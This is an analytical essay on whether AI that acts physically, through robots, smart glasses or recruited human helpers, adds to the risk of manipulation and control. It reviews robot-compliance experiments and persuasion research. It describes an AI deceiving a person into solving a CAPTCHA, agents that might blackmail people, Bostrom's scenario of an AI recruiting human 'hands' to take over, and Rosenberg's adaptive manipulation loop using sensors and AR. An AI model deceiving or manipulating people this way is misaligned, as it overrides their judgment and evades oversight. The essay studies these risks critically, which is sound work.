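# Whether AI that acts in the physical world raises the risk of manipulation and control

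## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid robot or a delivery robot. A few of these machines have begun to work in people's kitchens. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, June 2026) describes a humanoid in a model apartment in Wuhan that took a spoken request for breakfast, fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. Its maker, GigaAI, had put a first batch of 100 into household testing. According to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), the maker of another robot says its machine can chop vegetables. Experts cited in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

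*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI that acts in the physical world, imagines a household robot that talks about politics with its American owners. The robot runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gives them "a subtle yet continuous stream of misinformation" while it folds laundry or helps cook dinner. The owners could get the same sentences from a chatbot on a phone. Does it matter that they come from a machine that also hands them their plates, moves around the house and can see who is at the table?

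Some researchers think AI that can both persuade people and act in the physical world could deceive and control them on a large scale. Others think this fear is overstated, because persuasion that works in an experiment mostly fails in daily life. The two groups often mean different things by "persuade", "act" and "control", so these terms need to be defined first.

### Three ways of acting in the physical world

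"World-acting AI" means any AI system whose outputs change the physical world. Systems with bodies, such as the robot cook, are the most visible examples, but the term also covers systems without bodies.

An AI can instead act through devices that other companies have already installed or that people wear. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a detached head of 1X's Neo humanoid robot that would sit on a mantelpiece and run the smart home. The head could not lift objects, but it could still change its owner's surroundings through the locks, heating and lights. Smart glasses and earpieces can pick up what the wearer sees or hears and show or speak words to the wearer as they make a choice.

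The remaining way is to get a person to do it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a language model faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model led a person to believe that it was a visually impaired human so that the person would solve the puzzle for it. That task took place on a screen, but a request to carry a parcel or open a gate would have the same structure. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can also pay for things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions agents that might order presents for a person they are trying to influence, or blackmail that person.

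Persuasion plays a different part in this last case. A robot that cooks for someone and then talks politics might be more persuasive because of the physical help, whereas a model that recruits a helper uses persuasion to get a physical act done. The two cases work differently, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide well. A robot that sets out two parties' tax plans, with the figures,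 is using rational persuasion. It is manipulating its owner if it waits until they are upset about a bill and then says that everyone else in the street has already switched parties.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw in a real conversation than in theory. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. They also point out that rational persuasion can cause harm. For example, someone can have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation, meanwhile, sometimes does no harm beyond the disrespect it involves.

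Philosophers have not settled what makes influence manipulative. The accounts collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mostly fall into three families, which hold that manipulation bypasses reason, tricks the person or pressures the person. None covers every case. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative either. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs, for example, seems fair. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that exploits biases, emotions or false information instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. This still leaves hard cases, where two careful researchers could label the same transcript differently.

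What it does make clear is that truth is no defence. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true and they carry the same information. A surgeon who picks the first because it will get the patient to agree has told no lie, and may still have manipulated the patient. (Whether the surgeon really has is a live argument, because one figure or the other has to come first.)

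Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to obtain some result. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Saying something false by mistake is not deception. Suppose the kitchen robot's temperature probe is faulty, and the robot announces that the chicken is cooked and switches off the oven. The statement is false but sincere, in that the robot acts on the same reading it reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) makes the same point about people, who do not lie when they say something false that they believe.

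Applying that to a machine looks awkward, because people disagree about whether a machine believes or intends anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using a definition from Ward and colleagues that is based on conduct. Under this definition, a system that promotes a claim is persuading if it acts as though the claim were true, and deceiving if it acts as though the claim were false. A system can also deceive by making true statements or by leaving something out.

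AI can also deceive without words. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts any action that conveys a false impression as deception. This matters more for a machine with a face than for a chat window. If a robot tilts its head as if weighing an argument when its operator has already fixed the answer, it misleads people without saying anything false.

### What control would mean

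"Control" covers a wide range of cases. In the smallest, one person complies once, by taking a pill, opening a door or reading out a password. This need not involve force. In an example that the Encyclopedia takes from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, a physician makes it plain that a refusal will be upsetting, and the patient takes the drug while still unconvinced. The three ethicists call this physician "controlling", although the patient could have said no.

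Further along, a person hands a whole class of decisions to an AI system, such as what to buy or whom to believe, and stops checking. Further still, the same system steers many people in the same direction. The far end is lasting political domination. Perlo and colleagues refer to this when they write that robots could carry out mass surveillance and threaten violence for an authoritarian government, or take part in a coup.

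Persuasion plays a smaller and smaller part towards the far end of the range. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) follows psychologists in defining influence as something that works on a person's reasoning and does not physically force the change. A robot that blocks a doorway is therefore not persuading anyone. A robot that threatens to block it is using coercion, which El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish from persuasion because the person cannot reasonably resist it. They wrote in 2024 that current AI could not physically coerce people, but that progress in robotics might change that.

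So an experiment in which a robot gets a volunteer to change an answer is evidence about the near end of the range. An argument about the far end needs further premises, which could all be true but don't follow from the experiment: that the effect lasts, that it can be repeated on the same people, that many machines influence people in the same direction, and that rivals, courts and other sources of information fail to counteract that influence.

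It also matters who does the controlling. The same persuasive sentence could come from the robot's maker, a government with access to the software, a thief who has broken into it, or the AI system itself, pursuing its own goal. The effect on the listener may be the same in all four cases, but the remedies have little in common.

### Total risk and added risk

The total risk of AI manipulation includes everything that persuasive AI might do, even through an ordinary chat window. The added risk is the part that would disappear if the same AI could not act in the physical world. The dispute about robots, wearables and recruited helpers is about the added risk, although much of the evidence people cite concerns the total risk.

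Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot moves its users' opinion of a policy by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and that the same model with the same instructions moves them by 10 points when it speaks through a robot. The robot's total effect is 10 points, but its body accounts for only 2 of them. A newspaper could truthfully report that a robot shifted opinion by 10 points and still mislead readers about how much the body contributed. The body's effect could also be zero, or negative if people find the robot creepy and stop listening.

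Strong evidence that chatbots persuade people raises the estimate of the total risk, but doesn't change the estimate of how much risk a physical body adds. A finding that robots persuade no better than AI on a screen would not reduce concern about AI on a screen. Perlo and colleagues accept that many of the risks they describe extend those of AI without a body, but argue that some are new.

Comparing single conversations can miss part of the risk that physical action adds. A household robot might be no more persuasive per sentence than a phone assistant, but it might be present for many more hours or learn things about its owner that make a later message more effective. Physical action could also let it influence people through rewards and threats. A fair estimate of the added risk has to include these effects, which are harder to measure than a change of opinion after a ten-minute conversation.

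### How researchers measure persuasion

The usual method is simple. Participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then read a message or hold a conversation, then rate the statement again. Chance decides who meets the persuader and who goes into a control group, which does not. People's answers drift for all sorts of reasons, including boredom and second thoughts, so researchers subtract the control group's change:

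effect = (average change in the persuaded group) − (average change in the control group)

If the persuaded group goes from 50 to 58 and the control group from 50 to 52, the effect is 6 percentage points. When the outcome is yes or no, such as signing a petition, a percentage point means one person in a hundred. A rise from 40 signers in a hundred to 46 is 6 percentage points, but it can also be reported as a 15% increase, because 6 is 15% of 40.

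Results from studies that use different scales can be compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. If answers to the policy question have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 6 points is 6/25, or 0.24 standard deviations. The same 6 points would be a larger effect in standard deviations if nearly everyone gave a similar answer.

A study's result depends on what its control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared participants who talked with a model that argued for one side with a control group that read information cards, which also favoured one side. The study therefore measures what a conversation does beyond a slanted text. If the control group had read nothing, or had read about gardening, the study would have measured something different. A study of what a physical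 body adds should have its control group talk with the same model on a screen.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguished two measures of manipulation. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. They call the second "persuasive" efficacy because a 6-point change looks the same on the scale whether good reasons or a frightening story produced it. Besides stating their opinions, participants chose whether to commit themselves in principle and whether to commit money.

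The number of participants limits what a study can detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points and 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 10 points either way, too wide to detect the 2-point gap in the invented example above. With 5,000 in each group, it is about 1 point. Online studies can recruit thousands of people, but a study with a robot needs a room, a working machine and someone to watch it. The added risk, which is the smaller quantity and the one in dispute, is therefore also more expensive to measure.

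Preregistration guards against a different problem, selective reporting. Researchers publish their hypothesis, the outcome they will measure and the analysis they will run before they collect data. Otherwise, a team that measured twenty outcomes could report only the one that showed an effect. Preregistration makes a surprising result easier to trust, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen question.

Most of these studies are survey experiments, in which paid participants answer questions before and after an assigned message or conversation. Because they are paid, participants give the message attention that a persuader in ordinary life would have to win. A field experiment randomises people during their ordinary use of a product or in their ordinary surroundings, where they can ignore the message, walk away or ask a friend. The two camps disagree strongly about how much of the effect found in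 survey experiments remains in these conditions. For household robots, a field experiment might give the same machine to several hundred families and randomly choose which machines argue for a policy. This would be slow and expensive, and it would face an objection that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises about realistic tests of manipulation in general, which is that testing whether manipulation works requires trying it on people in their own lives.

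## Whether people obeyed and trusted robots in experiments before language models, 2011 to 2022

Before language models could supply the conversation, researchers tested whether people would do what robots asked. The robots spoke prepared lines or only beeped, and a hidden person often steered them. Some experiments compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen, but those involving a fake fire, a locked dormitory or a treasure hunt did not.

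### The same robot in the room and on a screen

Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people help a humanoid robot move books. Some met the robot in person and others saw it over live video. Both groups greeted it and cooperated readily, but people were more likely to comply with an odd request, to put books in the trash, when the robot was in the room. They also gave it more personal space. The difference remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video, so it probably wasn't just because gestures are harder to read on a flat screen. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, cite the experiment as evidence that people find a robot more trustworthy when it is present. An equally plausible explanation is that people find it harder to refuse a robot standing in front of them.

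*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with virtual agents. Robots were more persuasive and were seen more favourably when they were in the same room as the person than when they appeared on a screen. Whether the screen showed a real robot on video or an animated character made no clear difference. Li concluded that people respond to a robot being in the same place as they are.

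Li recorded the direction of each effect but did not estimate a combined size. The review therefore supports the claim that a robot in the room tends to be more persuasive, but it doesn't show how much more. It also covered outcomes other than persuasion, such as how well people performed a task.

*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* describes an experiment that better separates the effect of a robot's physical presence from the effects of its advice, voice and appearance. In it, 100 people solved puzzles. One group had no advice and another had random advice from a robot. The other three had personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot itself in the room. According to the title, people learned more with the robot present. Each group had only about 20 people, though, and a finding about learning from good advice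 may not tell us whether people would give in to bad advice.

A robot's body can also be a disadvantage. *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) compared the two in a health interview and described the existing evidence of any difference between them as sparse. People remembered less of the conversation after talking with the real robot, possibly because it distracted them.

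### A fire, a dormitory and a treasure hunt

Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech simulated a fire to test whether people would trust a robot in an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

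Robinette gave two accounts of how many volunteers followed the robot. Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that all of them did. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), he says that 37 of the 42 followed it, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Both accounts can be true if the first refers only to the main experiment, which had 26 participants according to Booth and colleagues. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just watched it lose its way. That leaves 16 people in smaller trials where the robot failed more badly, and 11 of them followed it. In the most extreme trial, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still went where it pointed.

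This may be weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because some of the volunteers may not have known they had a choice of exits. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues note in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had entered by.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, the same team (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The physical robot may not explain why people behaved differently in the real building, because that experiment also had smoke and an alarm, and it had no version in which a lit arrow or a recorded voice gave the same bad directions.

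In March 2016, Booth and colleagues took a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, out of the laboratory and placed it at the card-access doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in or out. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who had followed residents inside. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies branded with the name of an invented company, Robot Grub, and added, "I am making a delivery." The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

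| What the robot asked | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The dormitory study comes closest to a field experiment of any in this literature. It randomly varied which version of the robot people met, and they had not volunteered beforehand. Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, but they were four times as likely to comply when it had a box of cookies and a false story. The robot's body had hardly changed, so the increase came from giving it a plausible reason to be there. A human thief could use the same kind of pretext, for example by carrying a pizza box.

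Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that being with others reassured people, or that people in groups kept their doubts to themselves. In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers collected some of these worries in interviews afterwards, when they asked people who had helped what had concerned them, so some may have thought of a bomb only when asked. The statistical evidence for a link between mentioning a bomb and helping was weak (p = 0.078, meaning that if there were no link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 8 times in 100).

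The third experiment tested manipulation more directly. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) modeled their experiment on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The steps are to collect information about the target, build trust and then exploit it. Their robot was iCub, a humanoid with a childlike face. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details.

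Sixty-one Italian adults each spent a session alone with the robot. The session began with small talk that included questions banks and websites use to reset passwords, such as a pet's name or the year of graduation, and 92% of the participants answered all of them. They then went on a treasure hunt, in which anyone who found five hidden eggs within 20 minutes won €7.50. The robot gave reliable hints on request. It then surprised the 37 people who succeeded by offering them the chance to look for a sixth egg, for double the money if they found it and nothing if they didn't, and told them it thought they should try.

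All 37 participants gambled, including people who had scored high on a test of risk aversion. Only 16 found the egg. At that success rate, the gamble was worth about €6.49 on average (16/37 × €15), slightly less than the €7.50 they could have kept.

Aroyo did not test the same offer from a person, a screen or a robot that expressed no opinion, so it is unclear how much of this the robot caused. When asked afterwards, 62% said that iCub had influenced their decision and 24% said that it had not. Aroyo acknowledges that the stake was small and that some people were just enjoying the game. The answers to the personal questions are equally hard to interpret, because participants had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality and might have given the same answers on a paper questionnaire.

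A later experiment did have comparison groups. *Being Manipulated by Robots* (2020), a blog post, describes a computer game in which players pump up a balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts. People played alone, beside a robot that fell silent after telling them when to start, or beside a robot that urged them on. Those with the encouraging robot took significantly more risk, while those with the silent robot played like those who were alone. So the mere presence of a robot had no detectable effect in that game, and encouragement did. The design can't show whether the same encouragement from a loudspeaker would have worked as well. (The encouraged players also earned more, because people left to themselves play this game too cautiously.)

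Aroyo's thesis also includes an experiment on authority, with an android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese professor. Participants believed they were there to judge its teaching. The android made 14 increasingly strange requests. It asked people to take a photograph in a room full of signs forbidding photographs, to go behind a curtain they had been told to avoid, to delete data and to shred papers marked confidential. If they hesitated, it repeated the request, up to three times in all. On a scale where 100% means immediate obedience to every request, the 16 people in the analysis averaged 90% for requests the group judged acceptable and 75% for those it judged inappropriate. Some said they could blame the robot if anything went wrong.

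### Where robots did worse

In experiments that compared a robot with a person, participants usually obeyed the person more. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, gave volunteers a deliberately dull task, changing the extensions on hundreds of file names. Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords* (2014) describes the experimenter giving the orders as either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% obeyed the man, who wore a lab coat, and 46% obeyed the robot.

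Cormier and colleagues read this as a sign that a robot can pressure people into continuing work they would rather stop, and 46% is a high rate of obedience to a robot that barely reaches the knee. In *Can robots be managers, too?*, Young and Cormier (2014) suggested that robots might eventually take over some of managers' simpler tasks. But some volunteers discounted the robot's unusual requests by assuming that it was malfunctioning, and some seem to have treated a person behind the robot as the real authority.

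The follow-up, *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared a robot with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the type of body, or of whether people thought the robot was acting by itself. They suspect that the robot's apparent status matters more. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, but the result counts against the idea that a more impressive body reliably gets more obedience.

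Putting a robot in charge can also make people trust it less. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a study in which Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested 32 people with Pepper, a commercial social robot. The robot ran the session as the experimenter for half of them and assisted a human experimenter for the rest. People were more willing to trust its help when a human was in charge. They may dislike taking orders from a machine, or the human may have vouched for the robot by working with it. With 16 people in each group, it would be rash to choose between these explanations.

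McClurg (2025) summarises this research in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* and calls the findings on robot authority mixed. For example, Sembroski and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter, nearly the opposite of what Saunderson and Nejat found. Several studies that varied how human the robot looked found no significant change in compliance, although in one, people were more willing to comply with a robot security guard when they saw it as more human-like.

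Age made a clearer difference in a test of peer pressure. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, had people answer an easy visual question alongside a group of robots that gave wrong answers. Children tended to go along with the robots while adults did not, even though adults in similar experiments have gone along with a group of people. Adults may not resist robots in other tasks, however. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, cite a 2018 experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people changed their first answers to match those of a group of robots.

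At the end of the period, Washburn and colleagues had students in a university library follow a delivery robot and drop off packages. At the last stop, an emergency exit, the robot halted and played a sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a full minute. Washburn and colleagues take this as evidence against overtrust (trusting a machine further than its abilities or aims justify). The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the students didn't know they were being asked to open the door, so they weren't refusing. One pair said they were waiting for the robot to signal them to open it.

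### Why a body might make a difference

Franklin and Ashton argue that a physical robot triggers the parts of human social thinking that respond to influence from other people. This social presence explanation fits Li's finding that a robot's body matters only when it is in the same room as the person. If the explanation is right, the same words in the same voice should influence people more when they come from a robot than from a loudspeaker on the same table, and this advantage should last after people get used to the robot.

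Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the fire experiment, offered a different explanation, that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". Several participants told the researchers that the guide robot's lit sign made it seem legitimate, which supports his explanation. If people follow robots because they assume competence, visible failure should stop them, and sometimes it does. When Washburn's delivery robot nudged the emergency exit, all three students who were following it alone decided that it had malfunctioned. But Washburn and colleagues also describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a home robot asked visitors to pour orange juice on a plant. Of 40 people, 27 did it, and the rate was about the same when the robot had just been blundering about and talking nonsense. The visitors noticed these faults, so a belief that the robot was competent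 can hardly explain why they complied.

People who obeyed robots may just have been polite. In the Media Equation experiments at Stanford in the 1990s, described by a robotics researcher in The Conversation, people worked with a computer and then rated it, either on the same machine or on another one across the room. They were far more critical on the other machine, as if they did not want to hurt the first computer's feelings. Booth and colleagues think that something similar could get a robot through a locked door, because shutting it out might feel rude. Researchers could adapt the Stanford method to test this by having a robot try to persuade people, then asking for their decision somewhere else. If compliance drops sharply once people are away from the robot, they were being polite and had not changed their minds.

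The Media Equation result came from ordinary desktop computers. People can therefore be polite to a machine that has no robotic body, though a robot at the door may prompt more politeness.

Novelty may also explain some of the compliance in these experiments. In the dormitory study, one woman admitted that she had let the robot in only so that she could share the video on Snapchat, and others asked it to repeat itself while they filmed. An effect that depends on novelty should fade after weeks of living with a robot, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. However, Franklin and Ashton cite research in which people used a robot for longer than they used a computer because they preferred it. If that holds in homes, a robot's body might add influence simply through longer contact.

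Washburn and colleagues also suggest that joining a study may itself make people more compliant, because people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They cite an experiment in which housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely, three days later, to let a survey team of five or six men into their homes for two hours. A volunteer who throws out books or waters a plant with juice may be obliging the researcher who invited them rather than the robot. This cannot explain the dormitory results, since nobody there had agreed to anything. The plain robot did badly there with people who met it alone.

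### What small and scripted experiments can support

These percentages are imprecise because the samples were so small. Three helpers out of 16 is 19%, but the true rate among such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 43%. The android study had 16 participants, and the evidence on the worst failures in the fire experiment comes from another 16. Most participants were students or other volunteers at universities, and they had good reason to think that nobody would let them come to harm. One of Aroyo's participants said that the robot "behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it".

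The robots at Georgia Tech, Harvard and the Nevada library each had a hidden human operator, so strictly speaking they were not embodied AI. This matters less than it might seem, because a robot's influence depends on what people believe it is. In the dormitories, those who thought the robot was autonomous were about as likely to help it as those who suspected an operator, although they spoke to it less. The scripts are a more serious limitation. A robot that could only repeat "Would you let me in?" could not answer the student who asked whether it had a swipe card, though her group let it in anyway. These experiments tested the effect of a robot's physical presence with almost no conversation, so they may understate how much a robot that can argue back would influence people.

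Following a robot out of a smoky building is persuasion under a broad definition, because the robot pointed and people changed where they went. But they had no settled view about the exits, they had seconds to decide, and the robot was labelled as an emergency guide. Most people would follow a lit exit sign in the same way, and a misplaced sign would lead them into the same danger. The fire experiment is therefore good evidence that people can rely on a faulty machine in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot could change someone's vote or get them to hand over their savings.

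People who obey a robot do not always trust it. After people shredded the papers for the android, their rating of its integrity fell from 27.3 to 22.7 on the questionnaire that Aroyo used. If this pattern is common, people whom a robot has pressured into doing something may be harder to pressure the next time, but nobody in these studies came back for a second session.

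## The argument that persuasive machines in the world could control people, 2014 to 2025

The robot experiments tested single requests, such as opening a door or gambling a few euros. Meanwhile, philosophers and technologists were developing the much larger claim that machines might one day persuade people well enough to control them. Early versions of this argument had almost nothing to do with robots.

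### From one willing helper to a companion for everyone

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked whether software far more intelligent than any human could take over the world. He listed six abilities that would help it, including social manipulation, by which he meant skill at understanding people's psychology and persuading them. An AI that excelled at manipulation could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into connecting it to the internet, or persuade governments to adopt a course of action.

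Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", but such an AI would still need some way to act outside the computer. He suggested that it could break into robots and automated laboratories, earn money online and pay for services, or persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands". He illustrated this last possibility with a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI designs strands of DNA and emails the designs to laboratories that make them to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to mix the vials that arrive by courier, and the mixture forms a tiny machine that builds better ones. Only the biology would take extraordinary skill. Bostrom pointed out that people talk gullible strangers on the internet into following simple instructions every day.

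Bostrom's argument about persuading whole governments depends on persuasive power rising with intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom's book appears in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant among mice. His objection seems especially strong for persuasion, because the result also depends on the listener, and even a perfect persuader may fail with someone who has stopped listening.

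Widespread control might not require a superintelligence with plans of its own. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an online essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, considers what companies, governments and ideological groups might do with persuasive AI before anyone builds a system that can plan over months. The essay begins with reasons for doubt. Brief attempts to change people's politics mostly have small effects, and evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, but no campaign can supply every voter with a persuasive friend. AI might remove that limit by giving each person a companion or assistant that talks with them for months.

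The author defined three levels of success and guessed how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

| What the AI achieves with about half of the people who use it | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| They know that it may be lying, talk to it for as long as they like, and then trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
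| After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| They rely on it for answers they cannot check and let it filter the information they receive | 30% |

The author called these "very made-up numbers" and put the danger from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the danger from AI that pursues power for itself. But two of the points behind the numbers apply directly to robots. First, an AI can keep influencing someone without permanently changing their mind, as long as they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off, and a household robot would be there every morning. Second, people would come to trust an assistant on questions they can't check because it had been right about things they could. A robot that cooks and cleans well shows its competence several times a day, which might make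 its owner more inclined to believe what it says about an election.

The author also explained why persuasion suits machine learning, which needs large amounts of feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, with people reporting their opinions after each one. But people may not believe what they report just after a chat, or act on it a month later.

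Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, compared AI persuaders with human ones. An AI does not tire, costs little per conversation, and can draft many replies and choose the most persuasive. But they counted its lack of a body as a weakness. People decide whom to trust partly from body language and manner, and a language model that reviews a restaurant has never tasted the food. A humanoid robot would still have part of this weakness, because it can gesture but can't taste the food.

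They worried that persuasive power might become concentrated. If machines did most of a society's persuading, people's beliefs could depend on the small group who ran the machines, or on whatever the machines had an incentive to promote. For example, people might come to hold beliefs that made them more predictable and profitable customers.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

How would a machine find the right words for a particular person? Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, answered with an idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system close to a chosen state. A thermostat compares the temperature that someone has set with the temperature in the house:

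gap = goal − measured state

If the house is too cold, the thermostat turns up the heating, measures again and corrects again. Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, replaces the house with a person. The goal becomes a belief or a purchase that a corporate sponsor or a government has chosen, and the AI applies conversation instead of heat. It repeats the same cycle:

1. It says something meant to move the person towards the goal.
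2. It senses how the person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to overcome any resistance.
4. It goes back to the first step.

In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg gives the example of an AI that spreads misinformation about a political candidate. From stored personal data, the AI infers that one voter will respond to a casual style and emotional arguments, and another to formal language and logic. When a voter objects, it judges whether the resistance is factual or emotional and produces a counterargument to match. It can also record what worked, so that each new conversation starts with the approach that succeeded last time.

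Human salespeople do this too, as Rosenberg acknowledges. He expects AI to do it better because it can detect faint changes in skin colour, small changes in the pupils and facial expressions too slight for people to notice. It may also have a longer memory than any salesperson. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he adds that a platform could approach the same customer through many characters. The customer would think they were meeting strangers, while the platform used everything it had learned from earlier conversations.

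Cameras and microphones improve the second step of the loop, sensing the reaction. Smart glasses and earbuds also help with timing. In a guest article for VentureBeat in May 2024, Rosenberg described assistants that could fit a message to what their users were doing at that moment. An assistant in a phone might detect that someone is shopping for a car, while one in a pair of glasses would detect that they had stopped in front of a particular model and were looking at the price.

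Augmented reality, which places computer-generated objects in the wearer's view of their surroundings, would change what the AI can do as well as what it can sense. Rosenberg imagines someone wearing augmented reality glasses in a coffeehouse. While the wearer looks away, the system adds a simulated couple to the next table. The couple chat while the system tracks the wearer's gaze and pupils to tell when the wearer is listening. The couple then mention how happy they are with their new car. If the wearer seems interested in the engine, they talk about performance, and if the wearer's attention drifts when they praise the sound system, they drop the subject. The wearer influences the conversation without knowing that it is an advertisement. Rosenberg also describes shops that brighten the aisles where expensive products are sold, and streets where a simulated construction fence hides a homeless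 encampment.

This would work only if the wearer mistook the couple for real people, which is technically difficult to achieve. Rosenberg reports that in his early research, a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could break the illusion. He says today's smart glasses annotate the view without altering the wearer's sense of what is real. He thinks the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 can alter it, but they are bulky headsets, so anyone wearing one in a café has a strong reminder that some of what they see may be artificial.

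A household robot would add to both sides of the loop, because it could move to where it sees and hears best and change real objects instead of images. The first three rows of this table follow Rosenberg's account, and the last extends it to robots. Each device could also do most of what the devices above it can.

| Device | What it adds to sensing | What it adds to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | The user's words | The AI's words |
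| Phone or computer with a camera and microphone | Tone of voice, facial expression, pupils | A voice and a face |
| Augmented reality glasses | Location, gaze, nearby people and objects | Changes to what the wearer sees and hears around them |
| Household robot | Rooms, routines and visitors | Meals, lights, chores and how close it stands |

The thermostat comparison also reveals assumptions in Rosenberg's argument. A camera doesn't measure belief the way a thermometer measures temperature, because a smile can mean agreement, politeness or a wish to end the conversation. A system that adjusts its tactics to get more smiles may therefore get them without changing anyone's opinion. Extra sensors would help if they revealed something about a person's opinions that their words did not. Heating also reliably warms a house, whereas an AI may be unable to change a committed voter's mind whatever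 it says, however closely it watches their pupils. People can also leave, or become suspicious and resist.

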